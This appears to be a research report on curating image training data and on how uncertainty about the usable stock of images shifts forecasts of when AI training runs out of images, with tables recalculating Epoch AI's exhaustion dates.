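A good score from a model trained on selected images also does not prove that selection caused it. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* describes a simpler selection process than the DINO teams used, and attributes its model's gains to the training method, not to better data. It does not report a run on unselected images, so the effects of the method and the data are hard to separate.

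### The share of images kept

Most of the experiments with large pools kept between 7% and 15% of the images. The table also gives the reason for each number.

| Selection | Pool | Kept | Share | What set the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, CLIP score | 12.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 30% | Tests of several cutoffs |
| DataComp, CLIP score and similarity to ImageNet | 12.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 11% | Overlap of two filters |
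| Fang and colleagues | 12.8 billion | 1.9 billion | 15% | Cutoff on the filter's score |
| Fang and colleagues, larger pool | 42 billion | About 5 billion | 12% | Cutoff on the same filter's score |
| *DINOv2* | 1.2 billion | 142 million | 12% | Number of seeds and neighbors |
| Siméoni and colleagues, clustering | 17 billion | 1.7 billion | 10% | Balanced sampling |
| *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* | 2 billion | 134 million, without seeds | 7% | Number of seeds and neighbors |
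| *IronViT* | 85.5 million | 40 million | 47% | A target chosen in advance |

Taking 7% of 10 trillion images would give 0.7 trillion good ones and taking 47% would give 4.7 trillion, but neither number is an estimate of how many images are usable.

A search from seeds shows the difficulty most clearly. DINOv2 took four nearest neighbors for each image in a large seed collection, regardless of the pool's size. The matches still looked good when the researchers took many more than four, but they kept to four because larger numbers often returned the same image for several seeds. The 12% of the pool that they selected therefore reflects the ratio of seeds to pool images. If they had used the same seeds to search a pool ten times as large, they would have found closer matches but about the same number of images, and the share would have fallen to about 1.2%.

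Balanced sampling has a similar weakness. *IronViT* set the program to choose 40 million images, and it would have chosen 30 million or 50 million if told to. The best share to keep, when found by testing, can also vary. For web text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that this share rose with the amount of computing, and predicted 10% for one collection and 30% for another at the same large computing budget.

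### Pools that were already filtered

DataComp's 11% is a share of images that had survived several earlier cuts. The same 1.4 billion pairs are less than 4% of the 40 billion links that Gadre and colleagues tried to download. Many of the lost images were missing because their links had died, not because they were bad, so a forecaster has to decide which denominator better represents the world's stock of images. The 88 billion candidates also included only images with alt-text on public web pages, which excluded photographs on phones and in private accounts.

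Users had already chosen which pictures in the Instagram pool were worth posting, and Instagram's moderation had removed some of the harmful ones. A phone's photo library also holds worse shots of the same scene, receipts, parking spaces and accidental pictures of the floor. A selection program would probably keep a smaller share of a phone's library than of the Instagram pool, though none of these experiments tested this.

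Researchers do not agree on what counts as an unselected pool. Siméoni and colleagues describe an earlier project at Meta as scaling up "without data curation". But that project's paper, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), says its billions of web images came through the MetaCLIP pipeline, which chooses image-caption pairs by keywords in the caption and balances how often each keyword appears. Further selection will help less, and keep a larger share of the images, in an experiment that starts from such a pool than in one that starts from everything on the web.

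### Discarded images that still have value

A picture that a filter rejects can still be useful for training, though less useful than another use of the same training step. A model trained on the unfiltered DataComp pool reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and models trained on random subsets improved as the subsets grew. When computing is fixed, each weak picture replaces a repeat of a good one. A developer with much more computing would repeat the good pictures many times, and a new, mediocre picture might then improve the model more than the fiftieth repeat of a good one.

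Many of the rejected pairs had good pictures. The best DataComp filter began by dropping every pair without an English caption, so it rejected even a sharp photograph of a temple if the caption was in Japanese. SigLIP 2, by contrast, trained on text in 109 languages. The DataComp filter then used CLIP scores to remove pictures whose captions did not fit, but a captioning model could now write new captions for those. Self-supervised training doesn't use captions. The 11% is therefore the share of pairs that were useful under one set of rules, and the share of useful pictures in the same pool could be several times higher.

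Selected images can also differ from discarded ones in ways that no test measured. In the DINOv2 comparison, the random set was better for outlining objects, so the 1.1 billion discarded images contained something the selected ones lacked.

### Tests that favor certain pictures

The DataComp score is an average of 38 tests, seven of which are ImageNet or variants of it. A filter that looks for pictures resembling ImageNet has an advantage on those seven. DINOv2's seeds, DINOv3's repeated ImageNet batches and the ImageNet stage of the filter by Fang and colleagues also favor ImageNet or pictures like it. If the tests used circuit diagrams and X-rays, the same researchers would have chosen different seeds and kept different pictures, and possibly a very different share of the total.

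Repeated testing strengthens the effect. Researchers who try hundreds of filters and publish the one with the highest score are fitting the selection to the tests, even if no test image enters the training set. Gadre and colleagues held back three secret tests for a year to guard against this. Automation could make the problem worse. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, an AI agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, wrote a filter for the smallest DataComp pool, received its score on the 38 tests, and revised the filter. One round took about four hours on a single graphics processor, so an agent could run more than 40 rounds in a week, each fitting the selection more closely to those 38 tests.

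## Why the best images depend on the task, the model and the budget

Selecting images usually improves a model, but which images are best depends on the conditions. Researchers have found that one set of images can train a better model than another, and that the order can reverse when they change the test, the number of images available or the length of the training run. No fixed ranking of the world's images can be correct in all these cases, so a forecaster can't simply decide how far down a single list developers can go.

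### Different tests favor different images

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues compared six sources of image-text pairs: Flickr, LAION, another web collection called Conceptual Captions, hand-picked Reddit communities, the stock library Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. They trained separate CLIP models on 5 million to 15 million pairs from each source. Villalobos and colleagues cited this study when they left image quality out of their 2022 forecast.

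The researchers tested the models on ImageNet and on four collections that show its categories under changed conditions: new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals, artistic renditions, sketches, and objects photographed from odd angles against unusual backgrounds. A raw score on a changed test mostly reflects how good the model is overall, so they measured effective robustness. When they plotted accuracy on a changed test against ImageNet accuracy, using a stretched scale, models trained on one source fell along one line, whatever the size of the training set. Effective robustness is how far that line lies above the line for ordinary models trained on ImageNet.

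Models trained on Shutterstock images were the most robust on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images were the most robust on the oddly photographed objects. On renditions, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. On the new photographs, the source of the training images made no difference. Wikipedia's careful curation did not guarantee an advantage over sources with little filtering.

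When a model was trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs, its effective robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result. But effective robustness leaves out the accuracy that a model gains from more data, so a developer who adds a weaker source may lose robustness and still get higher scores. The training sets were small, but Nguyen and colleagues expected the pattern to hold at larger scale, because CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million.

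A reversal also occurs when training uses no text. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Meta's researchers trained self-supervised models with 2 billion parameters on a pool of 2 billion web images and on two subsets of it. One subset kept the 50.3% of images that contained any text, and the other kept the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents, about 26 million images. Every run used 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the model saw each image in the smallest set about 77 times. They then attached each image model to the same language model and asked it questions from 16 tests in four groups, scored as percentages.

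| Training images | Charts and documents | Knowledge | General | Visual detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 26.8 | 47.1 | 72.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| 50.3% with any text | 33.2 | 51.7 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 47.3 | 70.7 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

The smallest set, 1.3% of the pool, raised the score on one chart-reading test from 23.3 to 47.5 but lowered the score on general questions by 2.1 points. A developer of software that reads invoices would choose the smallest set, while one who wanted general answers would do better with the whole pool or the half that contains text.

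The average does not show this choice. The smallest set raised the average by 2.9 points, but the chart group added 3.4 and the other three groups together took away 0.5. Without the chart and document tests, the smallest set would have scored 0.7 points below the whole pool.

Filters for image-text pairs can favor some parts of the world over others. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion pairs from public web pages for Google DeepMind, ten times as many as SigLIP 2 used. They selected 5 billion English pairs with a CLIP filter. Training on these pairs gave the best results on the usual tests, such as ImageNet, but lowered scores on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognizing household objects from many countries. A second filter, trained on multilingual web data, also lowered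 those scores.

The strongest objection is that a mixed selection can be best for every task. Siméoni and colleagues found that no single selection method was best on all five of their tests, but their combined set scored highest on every one. This is evidence that one set can be best overall, but they compared only a few sets, and the tests resembled some of the combined set's seed images. A developer can always rank sets by their average score on a list of tests, but the ranking then depends on which tests are included and how much weight each one gets.

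### Scarce images and plentiful ones

The amount of data also affects which pictures are worth keeping. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, derived this from a small mathematical model. Each example is a list of N random numbers. A "teacher" labels it positive or negative according to which side of a flat boundary it falls on, and a "student" must recover the boundary from the examples. Examples far from the boundary are easy, and those close to it are hard. The student does better with easy examples when the number of examples is small relative to N, and with hard ones when it is large.

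A simpler student shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. Suppose that it just averages the examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones. Its boundary will then differ from the true one by an angle θ, given by

tan θ = √(N/n) / s

where n is the number of examples kept and s is their average distance from the true boundary. The student mislabels a share θ/180° of new examples. With as many examples as numbers (n = N), a random selection has an s of 0.80 and leads to 29% errors. The easiest fifth of a large pool has an s of 1.75 and leads to about 16%. The hardest fifth has an s of 0.13 and leads to 46%, hardly better than guessing. Each hard example says almost nothing about the direction of the boundary, and its random features drown out what little it does say.

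Now suppose a better student has learned from many examples and has the boundary right to within one degree. Only about one random example in 180 falls between its boundary and the true one and can correct the student, and these examples are all close to the boundary. The easy examples confirm what the student already knows. Similarly, a clear side view of a Labrador is useful to a network trained on few dogs, but a network trained on many learns more from a photograph of a husky that looks like a wolf.

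Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a real image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten labeled categories. They scored difficulty by training several networks briefly and averaging their errors on each picture. As the starting set grew, the better choice changed from keeping the easy pictures to keeping the hard ones.

A network's earlier training also affects how many images it needs. Previous researchers trained a network from scratch on the hardest half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. A network already trained on the larger version of ImageNet needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of training on all of it.

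Later work supports the switch from easy to hard images as data grows, but suggests that it also depends on label quality. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) trained a network on part of ImageNet, then used it to label images and judge their difficulty for a second round of training. Keeping the easy images worked better when the first network had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. But the first network's labels also improve with more data, and the paper's theory predicts that poor labels favor easy images even when data are plentiful. The switch in this experiment could therefore come from more images, better labels or both.

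*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves a more extreme result for a similar mathematical model. When there are far more examples than numbers in each example (N), the best choice is to keep only the 2N hardest. If each example has 40 numbers and there are 4,000 examples, the student should train on 80, or 2%. The proof assumes perfect labels and a perfect ranking by difficulty. It also applies to students that minimize squared error, which learn unusually slowly from complete data. Their error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With selection, it falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, a rate that the student of Sorscher and colleagues reaches without selection. So part of the gain makes up for a poor training objective.

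Dohmatob found that when examples are scarce, keeping the easiest ones helps only if the ranking by difficulty is good. Otherwise, the student model should train on all of them.

The main objection to applying this theory is that real difficulty scores are far from perfect. In the model of Sorscher and colleagues, if the ranking network's decision boundary is 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, only a few of the scores they compared let them discard even a fifth of the images without loss, and the scores often disagreed about which images were hard. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) concludes that selecting data by such scores is generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% or less of it.

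These experiments all used labels for the final training. Sorscher and colleagues also found a score that needs no labels, the distance between a picture's embedding and the nearest cluster center. It worked about as well as the best label-based score until they had discarded 20% to 30% of ImageNet. For self-supervised training, the closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose Pixio model improved when their program favored pictures that were hard to reconstruct. Their pool had 2 billion images, so the result fits the rule for plentiful data, but they did not run the same comparison on a small pool.

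### Short and long training runs

A good image becomes less useful each time training repeats it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured this with DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs. They trained small CLIP models for 32 million to 640 million showings, counting each use of an image as one showing. One selection kept the 10% of the pool that passed LAION's CLIP-score cutoff.

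At 128 million showings, a model trained on the selected pairs averaged 7.5 points higher on 18 tests than one trained on the unfiltered pool. The advantage shrank in longer runs, and beyond about 450 million showings the unfiltered pool gave the better model. By then, training had used each selected image about 35 times.

They described the model's error with the formula

y = a · n^b + d

where n is the number of showings, d is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants. The constant b is negative, and it is further from zero for better data. When they ranked the pool by how well captions fit the pictures, ignoring any text printed in them, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. Doubling the number of showings therefore cuts the removable error by 12% with the best tenth and by 7% with the fourth-best, as long as no image repeats.

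To allow for repeats, they assumed that b halves after a certain number of passes through the data. After four passes, another pass through the best tenth of the pool helped less than a first pass through the fourth-best tenth, which implies a half-life of four or five passes. Their formula predicted that a developer who wants the best ImageNet score should use the top 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million showings, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

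An example with invented numbers shows how the best selection changes while the images stay the same. Suppose a pool has 10 million good images and 90 million weak ones. A good image is worth 8 points the first time it is shown and a weak one is worth 3. Each repeat is worth half as much as the showing before it, so a good image is next worth 4, then 2, and a weak one 1.5. The table gives the total value of a training run in millions of points.

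| Showings (millions) | Good images only | Random images from the pool | Best mixture | Share of the pool in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 35 | 80 | 10% |
| 20 | 120 | 70 | 120 | 10% |
| 50 | 155 | 175 | 210 | 40% |
| 100 | 160 | 350 | 360 | 90% |

With 20 million showings, the developer should show every good image twice and skip the weak ones, because a second showing of a good image is worth 4 points and a first showing of a weak image is worth 3. A third showing of a good image is worth only 2 points, so any further showings should go to weak images. With 100 million showings, the developer should show each good image twice and 80 million of the 90 million weak images once. With that many showings, training on good images alone is worth less than half as much as training on images drawn at random from the pool.

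The effect may be smaller than the example suggests. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the top 10% of a web text collection for ten passes and on the whole collection for one. The selected text gave better models at several computing budgets. They had to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes memorizing harder, and without the increase the repeated text was much less useful. They also expected the larger collection to give better models once computing became much more plentiful than data, so they agree with Goyal and colleagues that the reversal happens but disagree about when.

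With larger pools, unfiltered data may also take longer to overtake filtered data, as Goyal and colleagues noted. CLIP training compares each picture with many texts, so ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons. In Meta's experiment with charts and documents, the smallest set had the highest average score even though training used each of its pictures 77 times. DINO-style training shows different crops of a picture each time, which may be why repetition did less harm there, but the chart scores could also have hidden a loss from repetition.

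The effect of repeating training data also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues trained models of the same size on either 100 billion different pairs or 10 billion pairs shown ten times each. The ImageNet error was 24.9% with the larger set and 25.6% with the smaller one. The gap was much wider when the models had to guess where a photograph of a household item came from, with an error of 53.7% for the larger set and 59.1% for the smaller one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the smaller set did better, with an error of 19.8% against 21.4%. New images helped most with subjects that are rare on the web.

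The best cutoff for text has moved in the same direction. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% to the top 30% when the computing budget grew a thousandfold. The models grew along with the data, and the shift appeared even when no text was repeated, so repetition cannot be the only reason. Larger models seem to gain more from variety.

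### Images that are bad for every purpose

Some files are useless for any task, model or budget. A damaged file that won't open has no pixels to train on. A black video frame has no parts to tell apart, and a model can fill in its hidden patches perfectly without learning anything about the world. Software that detects a covered camera would need a few black frames, but a developer can generate them.

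Exact copies are also useless for any task, model or budget, because a developer who wants a repeat can show the model the original again. A count of usable images can therefore leave them out.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that web pages with many duplicates in the researchers' filtered text collection tended to be better training data than pages with few. A model trained on one copy of each page that had at least seven copies averaged 45.8 across 22 tests, compared with 44.4 for a model trained on a random sample, though it did worse on a separate test of knowledge. The same rule would work badly for web images, because an icon for missing images can have hundreds of thousands of copies.

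Low-quality images are harder to rule out than damaged ones because their usefulness depends on what the developer plans to do with them. Blurred photographs helped diffusion models in experiments by Daras and colleagues, and a filter against plain backgrounds probably removed charts that another image model needed.

### How much of quality is shared

Filters built for one set of tests often help with others, so quality can't be entirely relative. In the clearest experiment, which used text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected web pages that resembled questions from 39 tests, trained models on them, and measured the models on ten other tests. They beat models trained on a standard filtered collection at every budget. Selecting pages for the ten tests directly gave the best scores on those tests but weakened the models' broader abilities.

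*20/20 Vision Language Models* reports that curating the training data for models that answer questions about pictures raised their average score by 7.2 points on nine tests that differed from that data. But the curation also added machine-made examples.

Researchers can also produce a single score if they first decide which tests matter. *Filter Like You Test* trains a model to score image-text pairs by whether they help with the chosen tests, using signals from those tests' training sets. It can also merge the scores of several other filters into one. When it draws the final training set, it lowers a pair's chance of selection each time that pair is selected, much as the value of a showing falls in the example with invented numbers. The resulting ranking is useful for the chosen tests, but other tests could produce a different one.

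Only about one in seven of the images that *IronViT*'s developers discarded was damaged, of poor quality or a near-duplicate. They might have kept the others if the pool had been different.

Where researchers have counted them, duplicates and damaged files make up between about 8% and a third of the images in a collection. A forecaster can subtract a similar share for every developer, although nobody has measured it for private photographs. Any larger discount only makes sense for a stated task, model and budget. For example, the best DataComp filter kept 11% of the images, but that figure applies to one CLIP model design, 38 tests and a training run that processed 12.8 billion images, counting an image each time it was used. A developer with ten times the computing power, or one who wanted a model to read medical scans, would need a different figure.

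## How the uncertainty moves the date when images run out

The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training set would equal the stock if both kept to their projected growth. For images, Villalobos and colleagues put it at 2046 or 2039, depending on how they projected the size of training sets. Image datasets had grown slowly up to 2022, which makes the date very sensitive to the size of the stock. At the growth rates in their projections, a stock ten times smaller makes the date 12 to 26 years earlier, compared with about three years earlier for text, whose datasets grew much faster.

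### The formula

Let S be the stock today, D the largest dataset today, s the yearly growth of the stock and g the yearly growth of the dataset. The number of years until the two are equal is

t = ln(S/D) / [ln(1+g) − ln(1+s)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a stock holds 10 million images and grows 20% a year, while the largest dataset holds 1 million and grows 50% a year. The stock starts out ten times larger, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 each year, so the two meet after 10.3 years. If the dataset grows no faster than the stock, they never meet.

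Dividing the stock by some number k brings the date forward by ln(k) / [ln(1+g) − ln(1+s)] years, where g is the annual growth rate of training datasets and s is that of the stock. This holds whatever the initial size of the stock, so the effects of separate reductions add up. If removing duplicates brings the date forward by 3 years and removing poor images brings it forward by 19, doing both brings it forward by 22.

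### Epoch AI's inputs and dates

Villalobos and colleagues set D at 3 billion images, the size of JFT-3B, a private Google collection. They took the growth rate from *Trends in training dataset sizes*, in which Villalobos and Ho (2022) fitted a line to the dataset sizes of 55 notable vision models. The datasets grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, or 23%. The forecast uses nearly the same rate, expressed as a doubling time of 41.5 months, or 22% a year, with a likely range of 18% to 31%. The stock grows by about 8% a year at first and slows to about 1% by 2100, as the number of internet users levels off.

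The projection from past trends gave a median date of 2046 for running out of images, with a 90% range of 2037 to 2063. A second projection, based on forecasts of computing power and the rule that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, gave a median of 2039 and a range of 2032 to 2050. The paper's abstract rounds these results to a range of 2030 to 2060, while its list of key findings gives 2030 to 2070.

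Villalobos and colleagues also estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would markedly slow the growth of AI training by 2040. This estimate covers all kinds of data. It is the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch AI staff, not a result of the model.

The compute projection probably gives too early a date for images, because it relies on a forecast for the largest training runs of any kind, which are language models. Its median of 2039 requires image datasets to grow by roughly 65% a year on average, which takes compute growing about 2.7-fold a year. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, Google's image-and-text model PaLI used 1.7 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in 2022, while its language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24, about 15 times as many. By the square-root rule, a model trained with a fifteenth of the compute needs about a quarter of the data.

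### What the printed inputs give

If the stock starts at the published median of 4.36 trillion images and grows 8% a year, and the dataset starts at 3 billion, the formula gives 38 years until images run out if the dataset grows 31% a year, and 82 years if it grows 18%. The shorter time ends in 2060, 14 years after the published median date.

If the stock of images grows more slowly, the images run out sooner, because the dataset has less to catch up with. The table shows the year images run out under several assumptions. In the second row, the growth rate falls steadily from 8% in 2022 to 1% in 2100, which is close to what the paper describes.

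| Growth of the stock | Datasets grow 31% a year | 22% a year | 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year throughout | 2060 | 2082 | 2104 |
| Falling from 8% to 1% by 2100 | 2057 | 2073 | 2085 |
| 1% a year throughout | 2050 | 2061 | 2069 |
| None | 2049 | 2059 | 2066 |

Every date in the table is later than the published median of 2046. Datasets growing at the top of the published range would not have caught up with the stock of images until 2049, even if nobody had taken another picture after 2022. The median therefore can't come from the printed inputs alone.

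The formula comes closer to the published dates for text. With the paper's figures for ordinary web text, it gives 2035, which is within the published range of 2028 to 2039. For high-quality text, it gives 2025, while the published median is mid-2024. Whatever causes the gap affects images much more.

A higher growth rate is the most likely cause. With the stock slowing as described, datasets would have to grow by about 45% a year to catch up in 2046. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the historical trend for images had "stopped in the past four years" because some new models used far more data, and that they did not know whether these outliers marked a faster trend. They may have given the outliers some weight in their simulation, and may also have started it from a dataset larger than 3 billion images. A smaller stock is less plausible, because at 22% growth the stock would have to be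 about 70 billion images, under 2% of the printed median.

The code in the paper's public repository would show which growth rate and starting size the simulation used, how fast the stock's growth slowed, and whether the misprinted lower end of the stock's range affected the dates. The printed inputs aren't enough to determine these details, but they do show how the date changes with each assumption, which matters more for a forecast than choosing between 2046 and 2082.

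### A smaller usable stock

The next table holds stock growth at 8% and changes only the share of the stock that developers can use. The last row replaces the stock with the 136 billion images that Photutorial estimated were in Google's index.

| Usable images | Number in 2022 | Datasets grow 31% a year | 22% a year | 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stock | 4.36 trillion | 2060 | 2082 | 2104 |
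| 10% of the stock | 436 billion | 2048 | 2063 | 2078 |
| 1% of the stock | 44 billion | 2036 | 2044 | 2052 |
| Indexed images only | 136 billion | 2042 | 2053 | 2065 |

The 1% row is not an extreme case, because a developer limited to captioned pictures on public web pages would be close to it before removing any for poor quality. *LAION-5B* reports that LAION's volunteers found about 50 billion pictures with alt-text in Common Crawl's web archive, which is about 1% of the median stock. LAION's own filter then removed about 90% of them.

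The estimates in the indexed row are less certain than they look. If Google's index kept growing at the 22% a year that Photutorial's estimate implies, a dataset growing at the same rate would never catch up.

Uncertainty about the growth rate moves the date as much as uncertainty about the usable share. If the full stock is usable, images run out 44 years later at 18% growth than at 31%. At 22% growth, they run out 38 years later if the full stock is usable than if only 1% is.

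An error in the estimated stock moves the date less for text than for images. Villalobos and colleagues reported in 2024 that text datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the stock of text moves the date by less than three years, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the stock and still give a useful date. At Epoch AI's later figure for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year, the same error moves the date by about two years.

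The next table shows how far each uncertainty in the image count moves the date when images run out, assuming datasets grow 22% a year and the stock of images grows 8%.

| Change to the stock | Stock multiplied by | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the images are duplicates | 0.67 | 3 years earlier |
| Video makes up 40% of the stock, and only one second in ten is a separate image | 0.64 | 4 years earlier |
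| The stock is 10 trillion, as in Epoch AI's 2024 work | 2.3 | 7 years later |
| The stock is at the probable true lower end, 0.811 trillion | 0.19 | 14 years earlier |
| Only 10% of the images are good enough | 0.1 | 19 years earlier |
| Only indexed images are available | 0.03 | 28 years earlier |
| Only 1% of the images are good enough | 0.01 | 38 years earlier |

Uncertainty about availability and quality moves the date by far the most. The share of photographs that developers can use moves it by decades, compared with years for the total number of photographs in the world, which has had the most attention. The number of tokens per image cancels in S/D, as long as it is the same for the stock and the training set.

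### Image datasets from 2021 to 2026

The starting point of 3 billion was a little low for 2022. In November 2021, *LiT* (2021) described a Google model trained on 4 billion pairs of images and alt-text. *PaLI* (2022), published a month before the forecast, introduced a collection of about 10 billion images called WebLI, although PaLI trained only on the 10% whose text best matched the image. At 22% growth, starting from 4 billion brings the date forward by about two years, and starting from 10 billion brings it forward by about ten years.

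Later developers trained on sets of very different sizes. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a text-to-image model from the Chinese company Tencent, which kept nearly 5 billion images from a pool of over 10 billion. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), also from Tencent, reports 5 billion pre-training images. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained on about 800 million images, and for *WeLM-Image* (2026) the developers cut about 5 billion raw images to 0.6 billion.

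Meta trained Xray-Visual on pictures and videos from Facebook and Instagram, starting from over 100 billion of them. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of image-text pairs as over 15 billion in some places and about 10 billion in others. The number of distinct images is probably lower than either figure, because the researchers counted each sentence of a caption, with its image, as a separate pair and repeated pictures of rare subjects.

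| Year | Model | Training | Images or image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | LiT | Contrastive | 4 billion |
| 2022 | PaLI | Text generation from images | 1 billion, from 10 billion collected |
| 2023 | DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 0.14 billion |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | Mainly contrastive | 10 billion |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's scaling experiment | Contrastive | 100 billion |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 1.7 billion |
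| 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Text-to-image | Nearly 5 billion |
| 2026 | Xray-Visual | Several stages, ending with contrastive | 10 billion or 15 billion |
| 2026 | Lens | Text-to-image | 0.8 billion |
| 2026 | WeLM-Image | Text-to-image | 0.6 billion |

Epoch AI's trend predicted that the largest dataset in 2026 would have between 5.8 billion and 8.8 billion images. Whether the trend held depends on which models a forecaster counts. From LiT to Xray-Visual, contrastive datasets grew by 24% a year if Xray-Visual used 10 billion pairs and by 36% if it used 15 billion. Both rates are close to the trend. But Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained on 100 billion pairs, more than ten times the prediction. The record roughly tripled every year from 3 billion in 2022 to 100 billion in 2025, and no developer has published a larger set since.

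Self-supervised datasets also nearly tripled in size each year between DINOv2 and DINOv3, though they started small. By contrast, the two text-to-image datasets from 2026 in the table are smaller than the largest one in 2022, which had 4 billion data points. Villalobos and Ho found in 2022 that text-to-image datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year, a pace that would have taken the largest past 200 billion data points in 2026.

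A trend fitted to typical vision models was a weak guide to the growth of the largest training dataset. About a third of the models up to 2016 in Villalobos and Ho's collection trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, and this reuse lowered the fitted growth rate. But the largest dataset grew from about a million images to 3 billion in roughly six years.

Developers also publish less about their data. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's pre-training data as a "large, heterogeneous corpus" of web, licensed and synthetic images, but doesn't give its size. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their list of dataset sizes because the developers had not reported how much data they used. The largest published image dataset is therefore a lower bound on the largest one in use. If a company has trained on ten times as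 many images without reporting it, the date at 22% growth is 19 years too late.

The next table applies the formula with 2026 as the starting year and a stock of 10 trillion images that grows 8% a year. The first column of dates is based on the size of a typical large contrastive dataset, and the others are based on Google DeepMind's 100 billion pairs.

| Usable images in 2026 | 10 billion, growing 22% a year | 100 billion, growing 22% a year | 100 billion, tripling each year |
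|---|---|---|---|
| Full stock, 10 trillion | 2083 | 2064 | 2031 |
| 10%, or 1 trillion | 2064 | 2045 | 2028 |
| 1%, or 100 billion | 2045 | Already reached | Already reached |
| Indexed images, 136 billion | 2047 | 2029 | 2026 |

The dates now run from the present to 2083, a wider range than Epoch AI published. The growth rate in the last column is the least likely to hold for long, because tripling the data every year takes about nine times as much compute each year under the square-root rule. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the compute for the largest training runs grows only four- to fivefold a year.

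### Repeated passes

A developer who runs short of new images can train on the old ones again, and developers already do this to very different degrees. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) reports that Perception Encoder, a contrastive model from Meta, learned from about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Siméoni and colleagues report that its largest version trained on 86 billion examples, counting repeats, so it used each pair about 37 times, compared with about four for SigLIP 2.

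In their 2024 forecast for text, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the stock by up to five to account for training on the same data more than once. They based this on a study in which repetition was worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data, and lowered the upper end because only a very wasteful training run would reach 15. If images behaved the same way, a factor of five would delay exhaustion by 13 years at 22% growth, almost making up for a usable share of 20%.

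But repeating images can delay the date only once, because developers need new ones again after they have repeated the old ones as often as is useful. Mishra and colleagues tested how well repeats substitute for new images by training models for 500,000 steps on between 1 billion and 5 billion distinct examples, repeating the smaller sets to reach that number of steps. ImageNet accuracy rose steadily with the number of distinct examples, so new images were still more useful than repeats at that scale. However, Google DeepMind's comparison of 10 billion and 100 billion pairs found only a small gain on ImageNet.

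### Learning more from each image

Better training methods could reduce the number of images a model needs. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* describes a model trained on about a tenth as many different images as DINOv3, and under a third as many counting repeats. Its training method concentrates on the boundaries of objects. The model has 1.1 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as DINOv3, so part of the saving comes from its smaller size.

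DINOv3 shows that the training method can limit a model before it runs out of data. Siméoni and colleagues found that their model became worse at outlining objects after about 200,000 training steps. By then it had processed less than half of its main dataset, so a shortage of images was not the cause, and more would not have helped. They fixed the problem by adding a training objective that keeps the similarities between parts of a picture close to those in an earlier version of the model.

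In the formula, a steady gain in efficiency works like slower dataset growth. Suppose datasets would otherwise grow 22% a year and the stock grows 8%. If better methods cut the number of images needed by an extra 5% a year, the time to exhaustion in the 2022 forecast rises from 60 years to about 103. With an extra cut of 11.5% a year, datasets never catch up with the stock.

Past growth in dataset size already reflects past efficiency gains, so a forecast that extends this growth should adjust only for extra gains. Methods improved between 2010 and 2022, and datasets still grew. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that the most important new methods are those that let developers use more compute. Such methods can raise the demand for images by making larger training runs worthwhile.

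Developers can also train on images they would otherwise discard. The model in *LACON* (2026) trains on almost all of the raw images, each labeled for quality, so it learns what both good and bad images look like and users can ask for good ones. If this works for most models, the usable share rises from around 10% to nearly 100%, which delays the date by 19 years at 22% growth. A test in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* supports the idea. The model trained on filtered images scored worse on a measure of realism than the one trained on unfiltered images at all 32 points of comparison.

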